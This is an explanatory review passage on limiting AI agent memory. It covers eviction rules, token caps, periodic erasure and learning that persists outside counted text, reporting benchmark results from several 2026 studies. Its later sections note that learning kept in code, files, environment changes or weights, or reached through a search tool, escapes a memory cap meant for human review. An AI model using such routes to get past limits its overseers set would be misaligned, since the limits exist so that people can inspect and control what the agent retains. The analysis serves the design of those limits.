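When memory is capped, the choice of what to delete can matter a lot. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a memory of corrections. When an action fails, the system proposes up to four small edits and tests each from a copy of the original state, using a program such as a proof checker or a database. If an edit works better, the system can store it with the conditions for using it. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" may wrongly exclude those who are exactly 18. The system would store the correction with a note that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value.

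With the same limit on the number of records, the agent scored 65.3 when the software kept the records with the best measured usefulness, 59.8 when it selected by similarity, 54.2 when it kept the most recent records and 51.7 when it kept a random set. The best and worst rules differed by 13.6 points.

A tight cap could also lead a system to drop the conditions, since they take up space. When Pu and colleagues removed them, the share of memory uses that did harm rose from 4.2% to 6.1% on ordinary tasks. On tasks that resembled an old one but needed a different answer, it rose from 11.8% to 34.2%.

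CounterMem can store 200 records, and the model reads at most 1,200 characters of a record, or about 300 tokens. If every record were that long, a full store would hold about 60,000 tokens, and capping the store at 3,000 tokens would leave ten records. A 3,000-token cap on what the model reads would change nothing, because it reads at most one record per decision.

### A cap on tokens served per call

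*BudgetBench*, a protocol for testing memory under such caps, gives a precise definition. In *BudgetBench* (2026), a memory strategy $s$ turns the history $H$ into a text $H'$ that fits a budget of $B$ tokens:

$$s(H, B) = H' \quad \text{with} \quad \tau(H') \le B$$

Here $\tau$ counts tokens. The definition puts no limit on $H$, so the agent's loss depends on how well the strategy finds what the current call needs.

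In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much a searchable store can make up for a smaller context. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Their agent keeps a complete log of its moves and the resulting boards, which can reach 320,000 lines, and searches it with code. The software condenses the model's context when it reaches a set length. As they lowered that length from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, GPT-5.5's score with the log went from 41.2% to 44.3%, a difference within the noise, while its score without the log fell steadily. When they lowered it from a million tokens to 100,000 for Kimi K3, the score changed by at most 0.3 points with the log and fell by more than 5 points without it.

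Those limits are far above 3,000 tokens, and they cover the whole context. At smaller sizes, results depend on the task. With FlexA-Mem, a few thousand tokens were enough for AppWorld tasks but not for questions about past conversations. Xu and colleagues describe an underlying trade-off in which, under a tight budget, retrieval finds individual facts but doesn't preserve the steps of a long task, while a summary preserves the steps but loses exact facts.

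*CarryOn* (2026) tests limits as small as 64 tokens, but only for notes that the agent carries between steps of the same task. Claude attempted 168 AppWorld tasks once each with limits of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. It completed the most tasks with 128 tokens, but needed fewer calls and fewer tokens overall with 256. With 64, the software cut the notes short more often. Because there was only one run per limit, the ranking could be partly due to chance.

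A served cap also applies to each call separately, so an AppWorld agent that makes about 15 calls per task, with 3,000 tokens per call, could read up to 45,000 different tokens of memory per task. The cap would hurt most when the model needs many facts at once, for instance to compare details from several long conversations. It would also need to count search results as memory, or an agent could read its old log through a search tool without that counting toward the cap.

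### Periodic erasure

Erasing an agent's notes does little if the same information survives elsewhere. Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's own notes and programs after every model call, the shortest interval tested here. Without the log, GPT-5.5's score fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. With the log, which they did not delete, the score barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%.

One experiment with CounterMem let the agent test edits during the current task but saved nothing for later ones, which shows what might remain if the system erased its memory after every task. GPT-OSS-120B gained 7.1 points with this version as a ReAct agent, compared with 18.5 with the full system. As a Reflexion agent, it gained 3.4 points instead of 8.2. About 40% of the gain therefore came from testing edits during the current task, and the rest required memory across tasks.

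For longer intervals, suppose a gain of $g$ points appears after $L$ tasks and the system erases the memory every $N$ tasks. If $N$ is larger than $L$, the average gain is

$$g\left(1 - \frac{L}{N}\right)$$

The ACE results on AppWorld give a rough value for $L$. Starting the test with an empty playbook, instead of one built from the training tasks, reduced the agent's 17.1-point gain by 3.4 points, or 20%. On a test of 168 tasks, the size of AppWorld's normal set, a 20% loss equals a delay of about 33 tasks. Erasing the playbook every 50 tasks would then leave an average gain of 5.8 points, and erasing it every 1,000 would leave 16.5. The real delay may be longer, because the reported scores are averages that include the larger challenge set, and real gains build up gradually.

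Agents can relearn some lessons much faster than others. GPT-4o solved 99 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles starting from an empty cheatsheet, so erasing the cheatsheet every 100 puzzles would mean missing about one puzzle each time. Meta's recommendation agent, by contrast, took 20 rounds of slow experiments to cut its recovery steps by two-thirds.

In NetHack, a long dungeon game that ends when the character dies, the benefit also came late. Fox and colleagues had agents play five episodes in a row from the same random seed. The score estimates a human player's chance of winning after getting that far. In the first episode, the log made little difference. After five, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3's best score across 15 such series was 12.6% after three episodes and rose to 37.9% over the fourth and fifth. Erasing the log after each episode would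 have removed it before it became useful. However, part of the gain may come from knowing that particular dungeon, which wouldn't help in a new one.

More practice doesn't always make a memory more useful. Pu and colleagues saved copies of two memories, CounterMem and ReasoningBank, after 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 practice tasks, and tested each copy on new tasks. They repeated this with the practice tasks in five different orders. CounterMem's average score kept rising, while ReasoningBank's rose and then fell. Erasing CounterMem would therefore lower its score more the longer it had been learning. Restoring an earlier copy of ReasoningBank could improve its results without starting again from nothing.

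The reason for the difference is unclear. CounterMem tests its corrections before storing them, but in a separate comparison, ReasoningBank was still 10.4 points behind even when it was given checked outcomes. CounterMem also needs tasks with an automatic checker and a state that the software can copy, so its curve may not hold for customer service or web browsing.

Relearning can use many tokens. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, writing one playbook took as many tokens as the agent would use on roughly 3,800 tasks without a memory. For the one-pass version of ACE on AppWorld, the equivalent is about 230 tasks. An agent that learns during real work would use fewer tokens on relearning, because its attempts are useful in themselves and only the calls that write and edit lessons are extra. With CounterMem, the agent used 7.7% to 42.0% fewer tokens on the test tasks, but this figure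 leaves out training the part that selects records, so it can't show how soon the savings would offset the tokens used for relearning.

### Learning that a token count misses

The number of stored tokens is a poor guide to how much an agent can do with them. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same kind of log with different tools. It scored 23.1% when it could only read files, about the same as without a log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2%.

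Agents also turn experience into programs. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. The agent with the log wrote a simulator of the game and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. A program like this may be short, but it can work out answers that would take many pages to store. Programs can also save results in data files or change settings in the environment, and those changes affect later tasks even if the model never reads them as text.

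Learning stored in weights adds no text for a memory limit to count. CounterMem uses a small neural network to decide whether the model should see a record. The network has 98 inputs, two layers of 64 units and five outputs, for a total of 10,821 trained numbers. It stayed the same throughout the learning-curve experiment, including when the store was empty, so deleting every record would not delete what the network had learned. The 13-number update described earlier is even smaller. A rule meant to limit what an agent learns would have to cover everything that persists between tasks, including code, files and weights.

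### The case for limits

The strongest argument for a cap on stored memory is that people can read what remains. Someone could check all of a 3,000-token memory before the agent uses it, but not a log of 320,000 lines. Reading won't catch every error, though. The AppWorld rule to always give an answer, for example, looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the environment handles tasks that have no answer.

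Weaker recall can be a benefit, because an agent with room for only a few dozen short entries can't keep a detailed record of every customer. Alqithami found no significant difference in privacy scores between the smallest and largest memory stores. But most violations in that benchmark came from hostile prompts and expired data, so the benchmark is a poor test of how much personal information an agent accumulates.

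Smaller memories can also save money because the agent reads less text on every call, but limiting how much text the agent is given doesn't guarantee savings. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, the lower context limit nearly halved the input per game, from 46.4 million tokens to 24.3 million. But the cost barely fell, from the equivalent of 7.1 million full-price input tokens to 6.9 million, because less of the input qualified for the discount on recently processed text.

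Erasing an agent's memory removes false and outdated rules along with good ones, and it slows the build-up of experience. This helps anyone who wants a deployed agent to stay close to the version they tested. But if the agent can relearn, each new memory may differ greatly from the last, as playbooks from repeated growth runs did. The memory it writes after each erasure would therefore need its own test.
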